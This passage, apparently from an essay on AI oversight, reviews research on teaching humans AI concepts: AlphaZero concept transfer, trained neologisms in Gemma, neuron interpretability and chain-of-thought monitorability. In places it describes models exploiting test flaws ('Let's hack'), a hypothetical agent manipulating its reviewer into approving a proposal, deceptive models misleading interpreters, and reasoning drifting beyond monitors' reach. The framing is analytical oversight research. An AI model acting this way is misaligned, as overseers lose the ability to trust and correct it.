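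It would also be hard to check whether she had succeeded. The practitioners who judged Collins's tests had no particular reason to flatter him. If only AI systems practise the specialism, only they can judge whether she speaks it properly, and they are the systems she is supposed to be checking. She could rely less on their verdict by using the new terms to predict experimental results and seeing whether her predictions came true.

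## Teaching a chess program's concepts to grandmasters

Chess can be used to test whether people can learn a specialism from a machine that did not learn it from them. AlphaZero, a program built by Google DeepMind, mastered chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so it resembles Collins's lion among lions more than a language model does. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts still emerged inside it during training. But such networks may also hold concepts that people lack. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a different network that plays at grandmaster level, human concepts such as control of the centre could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper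 ones.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first posted in 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, and to teach them to four of the world's best players.

### Finding concepts nobody has named

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations, guided by a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The researchers took the continuation AlphaZero rated best and compared it with one from the same tree that it rated worse. At each position along both lines they recorded the activity of one layer of the network, which is a long list of numbers $z$. They then looked for another list, $v$, such that

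$$v\cdot z_t^{+} \ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every step } t$$

where the plus marks the chosen line and the minus the rejected one. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. (The condition needs some margin in practice, because a list of zeros would otherwise satisfy it.) Among the lists that worked, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size. This sets most entries to zero and leaves out whatever the comparison doesn't need. If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality points the other way.

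This method isn't told what to look for, so a list it finds might represent attacking the king, an idea no player has thought of, or an accident of one position. The researchers improved their odds by starting from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. They also chose two layers in which AlphaZero's games produced more varied activity than grandmasters' games did. In one layer, the activity spanned 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games.

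To test whether a candidate concept was teachable, the researchers collected positions in which the concept separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. As the student, they used the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program in fewer than a fifth of these positions. They trained the student to copy AlphaZero's choices in some of the positions and tested it on the rest. The student improved much less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control. The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

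The researchers then checked whether the concepts that passed the teachability filter were new to human play. They tried to reconstruct each concept from the main directions of activity that grandmasters' games produce in the network, and then from the same number of directions produced by AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. At these rates, 24 of 1,000 candidates would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

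A concept could pass the novelty filter without being new to people, because the researchers compared it only with grandmasters' games. An idea that players had considered and always rejected would rarely show up in those games.

### Four players and thirteen concepts

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that people learn best from tasks they can't yet do alone but can do with help, a range he called the zone of proximal development. This idea explains why Schut and colleagues made the effort to recruit players who held or had held world championship titles. A concept new to human play is probably too far beyond most players for them to learn it from a few examples, but it might be just beyond what a champion can do alone.

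Each player worked on three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
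| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 out of 16.) The players' combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and the results support little more than that. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. A total gain of eleven puzzles, spread over eight gains, three ties and two losses, gives a standard error of at least 0.32 by the usual formula. The gain could still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin. If one counts only whether scores rose or fell, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur by chance about one time in nine.

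The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The student networks had one, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions and then took the same test. The players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that top players already search for non-obvious ideas. That's reasonable, but player 1 had found none of AlphaZero's moves before the lesson, so a hint to look for strange moves could still have helped.

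### The bishop's detour

In one puzzle, White has to decide where to develop a bishop. The grandmaster chose e3, a natural square near the centre, while AlphaZero chose g5. Black then pushes a pawn to h6 to drive the bishop off, and it retreats to e3. The position is the same as the grandmaster's, except that a black pawn stands one square further forward.

That pawn matters a great deal in the line AlphaZero calculated. Black castles, White's knight captures on d4, a black pawn recaptures, and White's queen takes that pawn. Black's knight then moves to g4, which lets Black's bishop take the queen. Instead of saving the queen, White captures the knight with a pawn, the bishop takes the queen, and White's own bishop recaptures. White has given up a queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. But White stands better because the pawn on h6 has left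 Black's king vulnerable, and White would be lost if that pawn were still on its original square.

A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move to prepare the sacrifice of a pawn in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that what the puzzles have in common may not be immediately clear. Their best description is that the concept uses tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, but this is broad enough to fit many chess plans. Even so, the grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

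The players never saw such a description or even a label. The researchers say that communicating new concepts would require a common language between people and AI, and that they used puzzles to avoid needing one. The result is almost the reverse of Collins's interactional expertise, because the grandmasters could sometimes find the move but had no word for the idea behind it. Alone, this skill would be of little use to the invented reviewer. It might help her recognise the agent's pattern, but she also needs to ask what the pattern does in cases nobody has shown her.

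### What a teachability filter discards

A candidate could fail the teachability filter for several reasons. Earlier versions of AlphaZero may already have played that way, leaving no suitable student. The candidate may have been an accident of a single position. Or it may have been a real part of how AlphaZero plays that the student couldn't learn from examples. The paper gives one figure, 97.6%, and doesn't break it down by reason.

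Discarding concepts that a student model can't learn hardly matters when the goal is to improve grandmasters' chess, because grandmasters can't use a concept they can't learn. It matters more for oversight. Suppose the agent in the invented example prepared its report by the same procedure, and its discovery was discarded because no student model could learn it from a few examples. The reviewer would receive a list of teachable concepts and couldn't tell from it that the one she needed was missing. Schut and colleagues were not designing an oversight method, but anyone who adapts theirs for that purpose should keep the discarded concepts. One can measure how often an unexplained direction separates a system's chosen plans from its rejected ones without knowing what the direction means. The reviewer would then at least know how much of the system's behavior her list fails to cover.

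The filter also depends on the student. An earlier AlphaZero has the same architecture as its teacher, so it may learn things from examples that a person could not. For five of the 13 concepts, the grandmasters who studied them did no better afterwards, even though the concepts had passed the filter. With four puzzles each, this could be chance. The filter may also have rejected a concept that the student network missed but a person could have grasped.

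Removing familiar concepts would be another mistake in safety work. Deception is a familiar concept, and an overseer would very much want to know if a system was using it.

More fundamentally, both the student networks and the grandmasters were scored on their agreement with AlphaZero, so picking up any bad habit it had would have improved their scores. The risk is small in chess, where AlphaZero is far stronger than any person and people can play a game out to see who wins. But an overseer who has learned to make the same choices as a system will have trouble noticing when those choices are wrong. She would need to be tested separately on predicting what the system will do and on judging whether it should do it.

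### Later work in chess and Go

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with more players or a control group. The closest follow-up tries to put a chess engine's ideas into words, which Schut and colleagues did not do. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models why Stockfish 18, the highest-rated chess engine, preferred one move to another. The models had to express each idea as a short program that returns true or false for any board. They received four boards that followed the better move and four that followed a worse one, and their programs then had to sort 24 new boards. A third of the new boards came from lines that began with the better move but later lost the advantage, so they looked much like the good ones. A program's score was its lowest accuracy across the three kinds of board.

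Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1%, and the best of the eight models averaged 17.3%. In one position, Fable 5's idea amounted to White having a queen on d1 and Black a queen on a5, which was true of the examples but explained nothing. Press and Golubev then had each model build a set of ideas that occur more often in winning positions than in losing ones, and explain moves by choosing from it. This raised Fable 5's score to 29.6%. The method also produced useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi.

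Each score counts only the worst of three results, so it is not a success rate, and a program that tossed a coin for every board would average about 35%. Scores fall below that when an idea is consistently wrong about one kind of board, as Fable 5's was about the lookalikes. Fifteen titled players preferred the new explanations 60% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the preference may be due to chance. Press and Golubev say they measure whether an idea sorts positions well, not whether it matches the engine's internal reasoning.

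Their method requires an idea to occur at least one percentage point more often in winning positions than in losing ones, so an idea that applies to one position in a thousand can't qualify, however decisive it is there. Bjorken and Drell's rulebook for experimenters also left out rare exceptions.

Go professionals have been learning from engines for a decade without organised lessons. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human players improved after AlphaGo by breaking with traditional strategies. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) used an engine to measure how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depended on one another in games from 1980 to 2026. This "tension" rose sharply after AlphaGo beat a top professional in 2016, and professionals now play at levels close to those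 of a strong engine.

However, the rise began around 2008, when Go programs were much weaker, and we can't tell from a historical record how much of it the engines caused. Human error rates also climb through the late middle game as fights accumulate, whereas the tournament engines' rates seem to stay low. Players may have found it easier to learn from the engines how to enter complicated positions than how to handle them. An overseer could make a similar mistake if she picked up a system's habits faster than the understanding needed to use them safely.

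### A model that teaches its user

The grandmasters could not ask AlphaZero questions. Schut and colleagues suggest that future players might try their own moves against it and see how it replies. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Been Kim, one of the researchers on that study, goes much further and proposes that a model teach its users to understand it better. The model would hold a conversation over many turns, keep track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and offer help the user hasn't asked for. Kim and colleagues contrast this "agentic" interpretability with "inspective" methods, in which researchers study a model's internal parts.

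They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, and set puzzles at the edge of her ability. It might also name a new concept so that she could discuss it with the program. To find out whether she had learned the concept, researchers would ask her whether it applied in new positions and compare her answers with the model's. Without the model's answers, they would have to use an indirect measure, such as whether her rating went up.

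Teaching of this kind would be hard to study. The student's replies shape the lesson, so every conversation differs, and *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that the interpretation depends on the path the conversation took. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of students during development, and having the teaching model write a summary at the end that other people can check. They also admit that models often don't know why they behave as they do. A model could therefore sincerely teach something false about itself, and Press and Golubev's results suggest that today's models would often present a surface feature as if it were the concept being taught.

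Kim and colleagues acknowledge that conversation is an inefficient way to get a complete account of a model and may miss important behavior, especially if the model is trying to mislead. They recommend inspective methods for high-stakes uses such as checking for hidden goals. Their case for teaching depends partly on timing. In mid-2025 they judged that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they wanted people to catch up while that was still true.

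They do suggest one way to use conversation with a model that might be deceptive. Researchers could question it while altering its internal activity, much as surgeons talk to a patient during awake brain surgery, and check whether its explanations conflict with the changes. It should also be difficult to keep up a false story through a long examination. Both ideas seem promising, but they need an examiner who can recognise a contradiction. If she has no concept for what she altered, a false explanation of it may seem as plausible to her as a true one.

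A tutor that adapts to its student also has to learn what she doesn't know. Kim and colleagues note that a model's picture of its user can affect its behavior in subtle and unwanted ways, though they don't discuss what this would mean for an overseer. A cooperative model would use its picture of the invented reviewer to predict that "stability" would mislead her, and would explain the term. But a model trying to get its proposal approved could use the same picture to predict that she would never ask what the term meant.

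## New words for what language models have learned

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves still had no names for the ideas behind them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people will come to understand AI by naming such ideas. They propose neologisms, new words for concepts that a model has and people lack, or that people have and a model lacks.

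The case for coining new words starts from the premise that people and language models divide the world into different concepts. If so, understanding a model and controlling it are both problems of communication, because people must learn the model's concepts and teach it their own. Proponents argue that new words are the right size of unit for this communication.

### Whether models' concepts will converge with ours

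Hewitt and colleagues illustrate the premise but don't prove it. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised experts with the 37th move of its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move may reflect a general pattern on the board that nobody has identified. Hewitt and colleagues also expect that concepts people and models seem to share will differ on closer inspection. For example, OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. A new label would be a reminder that the neuron probably doesn't track exactly what people mean by sentiment.

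The opposing view is that such differences will shrink as models improve. Two hypotheses suggest why. The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, starts from the idea that most details of a system don't matter from a distance. To predict the pressure in a gas tank, for example, you need the temperature, volume and amount of gas but not the position of each molecule. Any capable learner should therefore learn roughly the same summaries of the world, including those behind everyday words such as "tree". The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is specifically about neural networks. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), it holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical picture of the world, whatever their design and whether they learn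 from text or images.

Researchers test the Platonic hypothesis by comparing models' internal activity on the same items. One method lists each item's nearest neighbours in each model and counts the overlap. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making networks wider or deeper can alone inflate similarity scores. They corrected for this by shuffling the data to see what scores chance would produce. This removed most of the convergence in overall geometry, but the neighbours still matched. For example, two models might both place "wolf" near "dog", but at different distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the loss of overall convergence can come from how the correction handles a network's layers, so whether overall geometry converges remains an open question. *The Concept of Representation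 in ML* (2026) instead questions whether similarity between models would show that they have all captured a single reality.

Oversight depends on whether models also converge with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats agreement with human brains as a separate prediction that needs its own test. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between models and people to widen. They argue that models may have become more like us while they were catching up, but that a system that surpasses us can do things we don't yet know how to do. This is compatible with the Platonic hypothesis, since superhuman models could all converge on the world's structure without sharing human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues also point out that a meaningless change to a prompt can drastically alter a model's answer. This shows that models fail differently from us, but it is weaker evidence that their concepts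 differ.

The best recent evidence for the opposing view comes from studies of individual neurons. Many researchers had concluded that a typical neuron mixes unrelated jobs. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. The figures depend on thresholds, such as how much weight to give weak activity. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

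If people can say what most neurons do, most of a model's concepts can't be very alien, but people can understand what a neuron does without having a concept that matches it. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but no English word covers all three. Shone and Dunlap also report that facts are spread over many neurons rather than held in single ones, though most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact.

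### Whether existing words are enough

Hewitt and colleagues argue for new words, though they concede that a description in familiar words may be possible for any concept. Without the word "house", we would have to repeat its description every time, and we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". They are responding to the objection that, even if concepts differ, longer descriptions are enough, because people often learn new ideas that way and perhaps can't understand what they can't describe.

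This claim is weaker than the one in the paper's title, because it implies that we could understand AI with our existing vocabulary, but with more work. That extra work would still matter to an overseer. The reviewer in the earlier invented example could have used a paragraph in place of the missing word, if somebody had written one, but she would have had to repeat it in every follow-up question.

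A word can also help a model more than its definition does. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) gave open models three examples of XOR, a logical operation that outputs 1 when two bits differ, and asked them to apply it to a new case. Adding the name "XOR" to the prompt raised accuracy substantially more than adding a description of the rule, presumably because the models' training data included many texts that use the name. Neither the name nor a description helped with the opposite operation, XNOR, whose name is about fifteen times rarer in print. So a new word has no advantage over a description until the model has learned from its use.

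### Whether a map of the parts would be better

Some researchers would rather trace every circuit in a model than communicate with it. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that this can keep up as models grow, and they point out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* without coming to understand it. It is also unclear whether to map layers, neurons, code or the atoms in the chips. They think a successful word is general enough to be used often but specific enough to be informative. "Thing" is too general, and a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would be too specific.

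The case for maps has since improved. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviors in models. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

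The size of these maps remains a difficulty. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs, per word or word fragment, to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. People might therefore be able to read any part of a map but find the whole too long to read. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that one reason for making such maps was to anticipate behavior that nobody has seen yet, so it matters what data researchers use to study the neurons.

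A map would still need words, because somebody has to label each neuron. A familiar label may mislead readers, and a new one needs explaining.

### Training a single word

Hewitt and colleagues tested their proposal on Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. A language model turns each word or word fragment it reads into a list of numbers called an embedding. Their method adds one word $w$ to the vocabulary and gives it an embedding $E_w$, initially copied from an existing word. They freeze the rest of the model, so training can change only $E_w$. If a prompt doesn't contain the new word, the model works exactly as before.

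Each training example has a prompt $x$ that includes the new word, a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. Training looks for the embedding that makes this quantity as small as possible, averaged over the examples:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)\big) \;-\; \log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_c\big)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \Delta_c = \log \frac{P_{\text{now}}(y_c)}{P_{\text{before}}(y_c)}$$

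Here $P_{\text{before}}$ is the probability the model gave an answer to the prompt $x$ before training, and $P_{\text{now}}$ is the probability it gives now. $\Delta_c$ measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become, and $\Delta_r$ does the same for the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and $\beta$, set to 0.2, controls how quickly further gains stop counting.

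The first term shrinks as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. That can happen even while both become less likely, as long as the rejected answer falls faster, and in early trials this led to garbled text. The second term guards against it, because it shrinks only when the preferred answer itself becomes likelier. (The paper prints a plus sign where the first term should subtract the starting probabilities. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, print the minus sign that the paper's own explanation requires.)

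Nobody gives the model a definition. The word comes to stand for whatever makes the preferred answers more likely.

### Length, variety and "good"

The first new word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". Before it was trained on the new word, Gemma never met such limits on the questions the researchers tried. They trained the word on answers of the right length, using a stronger model's first attempts as the rejected answers. Many more of Gemma's answers then met the limits, but an answer of the right length could still be flawed. One tiramisu recipe lists two cups of ladyfingers but never uses them, and it reaches its length partly through tips, troubleshooting advice and variations.

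The second word was for variety. A stronger model wrote several answers to each question, trying to make each one different from those before. The researchers trained the word to prefer each new answer to the previous one. They then had Gemma guess a whole number from 1 to 9, on the assumption that one of the nine was correct. Someone guessing at random finds the number within $n$ guesses with probability

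$$1 - \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^n$$

which is 69% for 10 guesses and over 99% for 40. Plain Gemma finds it in only about 20% of cases even after 100 guesses, because it strongly favours 5 and 7. (If it never chose anything else, it would succeed in two cases out of nine, or 22%.) With the new word, Gemma's guesses varied much more and it needed far fewer of them. This is a toy game, but the training examples were general questions, so the word's effect did carry over to a different task.

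Unlike the first two words, which gave Gemma human concepts, the third was meant to give people one of Gemma's. Gemma answered 50 questions seven times each and scored its own answers from 1 to 5. The researchers trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, to stand for whatever Gemma rates as good. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma scored the results 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good answers.

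When asked for a tiramisu recipe of the second kind, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. This fits its tendency to give low scores to refusals and to answers that disputed a question's premise, even when they were justified. An overseer using such a model to grade other models' work would want to know about this tendency, but the researchers could see it by reading the answers and scores. The new word only let them ask for more or less of the qualities Gemma scored highly.

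### Asking a model what its new word means

Researchers can also ask a model what a new word means instead of inferring the meaning from examples. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven behaviors in a newer model, Gemma 3 4B, and asked it for synonyms and descriptions, which they call self-verbalizations. The model had never seen a description of the words. Yet when asked about the word trained to produce incorrect answers, it described such answers as "like a digital shrug, a refusal to engage fully with the question".

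A model's synonyms and descriptions can be made up, so the researchers tested them by plug-in evaluation. They put each one in the prompt in place of the new word and checked whether it changed the answers in the same way. To get longer descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve questions and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condense the replies into one instruction. In the table, 0% means no change from Gemma's ordinary answers, and 100% means the behavior was as strong as in the training examples.

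| Target behavior | New word | Long description | First synonym offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | "detailed", −6% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | "exact", 36% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | "statement", 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | "solitary", 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | "unmatched", 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | "ineffective", 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | "small", 14% |

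On average, the words closed 92% of the gap, the long descriptions 83% and the first synonyms 25%. The 127% for wrong answers shows a weakness in the test. The training examples were factually wrong or badly flawed replies, but the condensed description is an instruction for Gemma to reply with things like a random word or string of characters. Such replies are certainly wrong, so they score well, but they aren't the kind of reply the word stood for.

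The long descriptions may also come largely from Gemini. One of Gemma's replies described flattering answers as "almost robotic" and overly formal, but Gemini's instruction begins with a warm compliment to the user, probably because Gemma's replies contained compliments throughout the questionnaire. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with "like". If so, the descriptions partly record Gemma's behavior as seen from outside, which is useful but isn't the same as Gemma being able to define its own word.

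Some of the synonyms seem to come from the words whose embeddings were used as starting points. The new word for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of "single", and the model gave "solitary", "lone" and "isolated" as its synonyms. None of these closed more than 2% of the gap. The new word for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise".

Other synonyms work on the model but seem odd to people. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. When they asked Gemma about the word for single-sentence answers, it falsely said the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and it listed "lack" as a synonym. The researchers then added "Give me a lack answer" after their questions, and Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The synonym also worked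 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

It isn't clear how special "lack" is, because another synonym Gemma offered, the ordinary word "text", cut the average to 17.7 sentences. Repeating the request with random words would show how much of the effect comes from the odd phrasing. But *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of the research, says that directly asking for a single sentence doesn't produce the same terse tone. "Lack" may therefore capture something in the training examples that the researchers' own label missed. The summary also says that nobody has yet worked out under what conditions models can describe their new words.

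Models sometimes coin words of their own. Park and colleagues trained a word for child-friendly answers in Mistral 7B, and when asked about it, the model produced "poornessily", which it defined as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. They suspect this was a failed attempt to write the new word, since the model's training included few examples of writing it. Hewitt and colleagues avoided the problem by preventing Gemma from writing its new words, so only people could use them. An overseer would need the system to use such words too, so that it could report a concept as well as respond to it.

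### What a working word proves

A word that reliably changes a model's answers is useful, especially when people can't define it. In the same study, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for Gemma on answers to which Gemini, a stronger model, assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. It would be hard to say in English what such answers have in common. Gemma produced them 67% of the time with the word, compared with 28% with five examples in its prompt instead. The word passed something from a stronger model to a weaker one without the researchers needing to understand what it was.

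A new word may add little where English already has a good description. Park and colleagues found that a plain instruction to write short answers closed 94.8% of the gap, while the new word closed 95.5%. For child-friendly answers, the instruction did better, closing 85.7% of the gap compared with 69.2% for the new word.

Someone who understands a word can also use it in new sentences, recognise cases of it and explain it. Models do this less well with the trained words. Hewitt and colleagues first trained each word in a single sentence, "Give me a … answer." In that sentence, five of the words closed an average of 101% of the gap. The average fell to 75% across several phrasings, and to 52% when a prompt asked for two of the words together. Training on more phrasings raised the 75% to 96% and the 52% to 76%.

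Recognising a concept is a separate skill from producing answers that show it. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) train a new word to absorb a bad habit, then delete the word before releasing the model. In a pilot with two small models, they tested whether a word could serve as a name for its concept by having the model pick out answers that showed the concept. Words trained only through requests like "Give me a … answer" failed in 11 of 12 tests, while words trained through direct questions about the concept nearly always passed. The pilot shows that requests of this kind, which Hewitt and colleagues also used, don't reliably teach a model to recognise a concept. It didn't measure how well the words steered the models, so it doesn't show that the same word can steer well and fail as a name.

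Models explained even the better-trained words poorly. Africa and Holmes trained a word on reckless advice about extreme sports in three larger models. The word worked in all three, but the models gave poor answers when asked 90 times each what it meant. Qwen's most common answer was "imbalance", with a few mentions of "risky" and "careless". Gemma's were "understand" and "lied". OLMo's were "entity" and "object", which again resemble the starting word, "thing".

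In most of these experiments, the researchers had chosen the concept themselves, so they could tell when a description of it was wrong. Suppose the invented reviewer's company trained a new word for the agent's pattern, using cases with and without it. She could then use the word to ask for plans with more or less of the pattern, and the agent might comply every time. But if the company had started the word from a copy of "stability", the agent might well answer "stable" when she asked what the word meant, and she could not tell if that was wrong.

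## Written reasoning in AI models as a language for overseers

If the invented reviewer asks the agent what its new word means, the agent writes its reply for her. Most of today's leading models are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. This text is called the chain of thought. Overseers read it, usually with help from a monitor, a second AI model that flags anything suspicious, but the model writes it to get its own work done. The chain of thought is therefore closer to the talk that Lawes and Michaelius overheard among local people than to the simplified speech those people used with them.

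One experiment supports this comparison. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), researchers asked a model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as whether it had used a hint in a meaningful way. The model wrote a new chain of thought and a new answer. Monitors' predictions of what the model had done improved more when they could read the new chain of thought than when they saw only the new answer. OpenAI tried few kinds of question and calls the results preliminary, but they suggest that an overseer should read a model's chain of thought even when she has asked it a direct question.

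### Why the text starts out readable

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why reading a model's written reasoning can work as a form of oversight: models tend to reason in writing, and they have to do so on hard enough tasks.

A model first learns to predict human writing, so it writes like a person when it works through a problem. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. They mostly don't grade its chain of thought, so it can contain things that they would penalise in an answer. For example, some models have written "Let's hack" in their chain of thought before exploiting a flaw in a test.

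Nearly all leading AI models are transformers, which have to write out long reasoning, much as most people need paper to multiply two large numbers. A transformer passes information up through a fixed stack of layers, and a result computed near the top can only get back to the bottom if the model writes it down and reads it again. A model with 100 layers can therefore reason for at most about 100 steps in a row before it writes something. After it has written 1,000 word fragments, the limit is about 100,000 steps.

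A model that has to write out its reasoning will produce text for people to read, but nothing in a transformer's design makes the words mean what they mean in English. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could use them as a private code. They expect people to be able to understand the text because models learn the habits of human language thoroughly before reward training starts.

For the models of late 2025, this expectation largely held. OpenAI built 13 evaluations in 24 settings to measure how well a monitor could predict things about a model's behavior, such as whether it had cheated. In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the chain of thought than with actions and answers alone, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. The main exception was a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user, on which monitors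 did very badly.

### Text that people cannot read

Reading a chain of thought can fail in three ways. The overseer may not understand it. The chain of thought may make sense but leave out what produced the answer. Or it may seem to make sense even though some of its words have changed meaning.

Researchers have mostly measured legibility and coverage, roughly whether a reader can follow the text and whether it includes the reasoning that matters. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores both. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists missing information, illegible text and mistakes by the monitor as problems. Neither paper has a separate category for words whose meaning has shifted. Text containing such words might well score high on legibility, and if a monitor misread it, people would probably blame the monitor.

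Leading models sometimes write illegible text in their reasoning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reprints part of GPT-5's reasoning from an outside evaluation, including the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." The paper also describes a 2025 study by Jose, who found that reasoning models sometimes write stretches of apparent nonsense inside otherwise valid reasoning. The models performed considerably worse when Jose removed those stretches, so the apparent nonsense seems to have helped them in some way that people couldn't identify.

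An overseer will notice this failure at once, and can refuse to rely on the answer or ask another model to explain the text. Sullivan and Koller cite work showing that models can compress text until people can't read it but other models still can, so a monitor might follow reasoning that she cannot. But she would then have to trust a translation she can't check, as with Davidson's Saturnian.

### Familiar words with new meanings

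Rewarding a model only for right answers gives it no reason to keep using words as people do. Two older experiments show what can happen. Sullivan and Koller recount that Mordatch and Abbeel (2018) gave simple programs shared goals and a set of abstract symbols, and the programs developed a code whose parts could combine, somewhat like a pidgin with no parent languages. Lazaridou and colleagues (2020) instead trained language models to play games in which one player describes something for another to identify, and some words changed meaning during training.

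Sullivan and Koller saw something similar in a small model they had rewarded for solving school arithmetic problems. In a question about the price of grooming a dog, its reasoning mixed up the cost of the grooming with the cost of the dog. A reader can catch this because she can see the question and knows what both phrases normally mean.

To study such changes in general, they treat human language as a probability distribution $P$ over reasoning texts $z$ and answers $y$ for each question $x$. They define the language drift of a model $\pi$ as

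$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{z,y}P(z,y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z,y\mid x)}{\pi(z,y\mid x)}\right]$$

Drift is zero when the model writes exactly as people do, and it rises as the model becomes less likely to write what people would. Sullivan and Koller prove that if reward depends only on the answer, drift can grow without limit while the reward never falls. If developers instead train a model to imitate a fixed set of worked solutions, drift can't exceed a certain limit. These results concern what each kind of training permits, and Sullivan and Koller say that reward alone doesn't cause drift.

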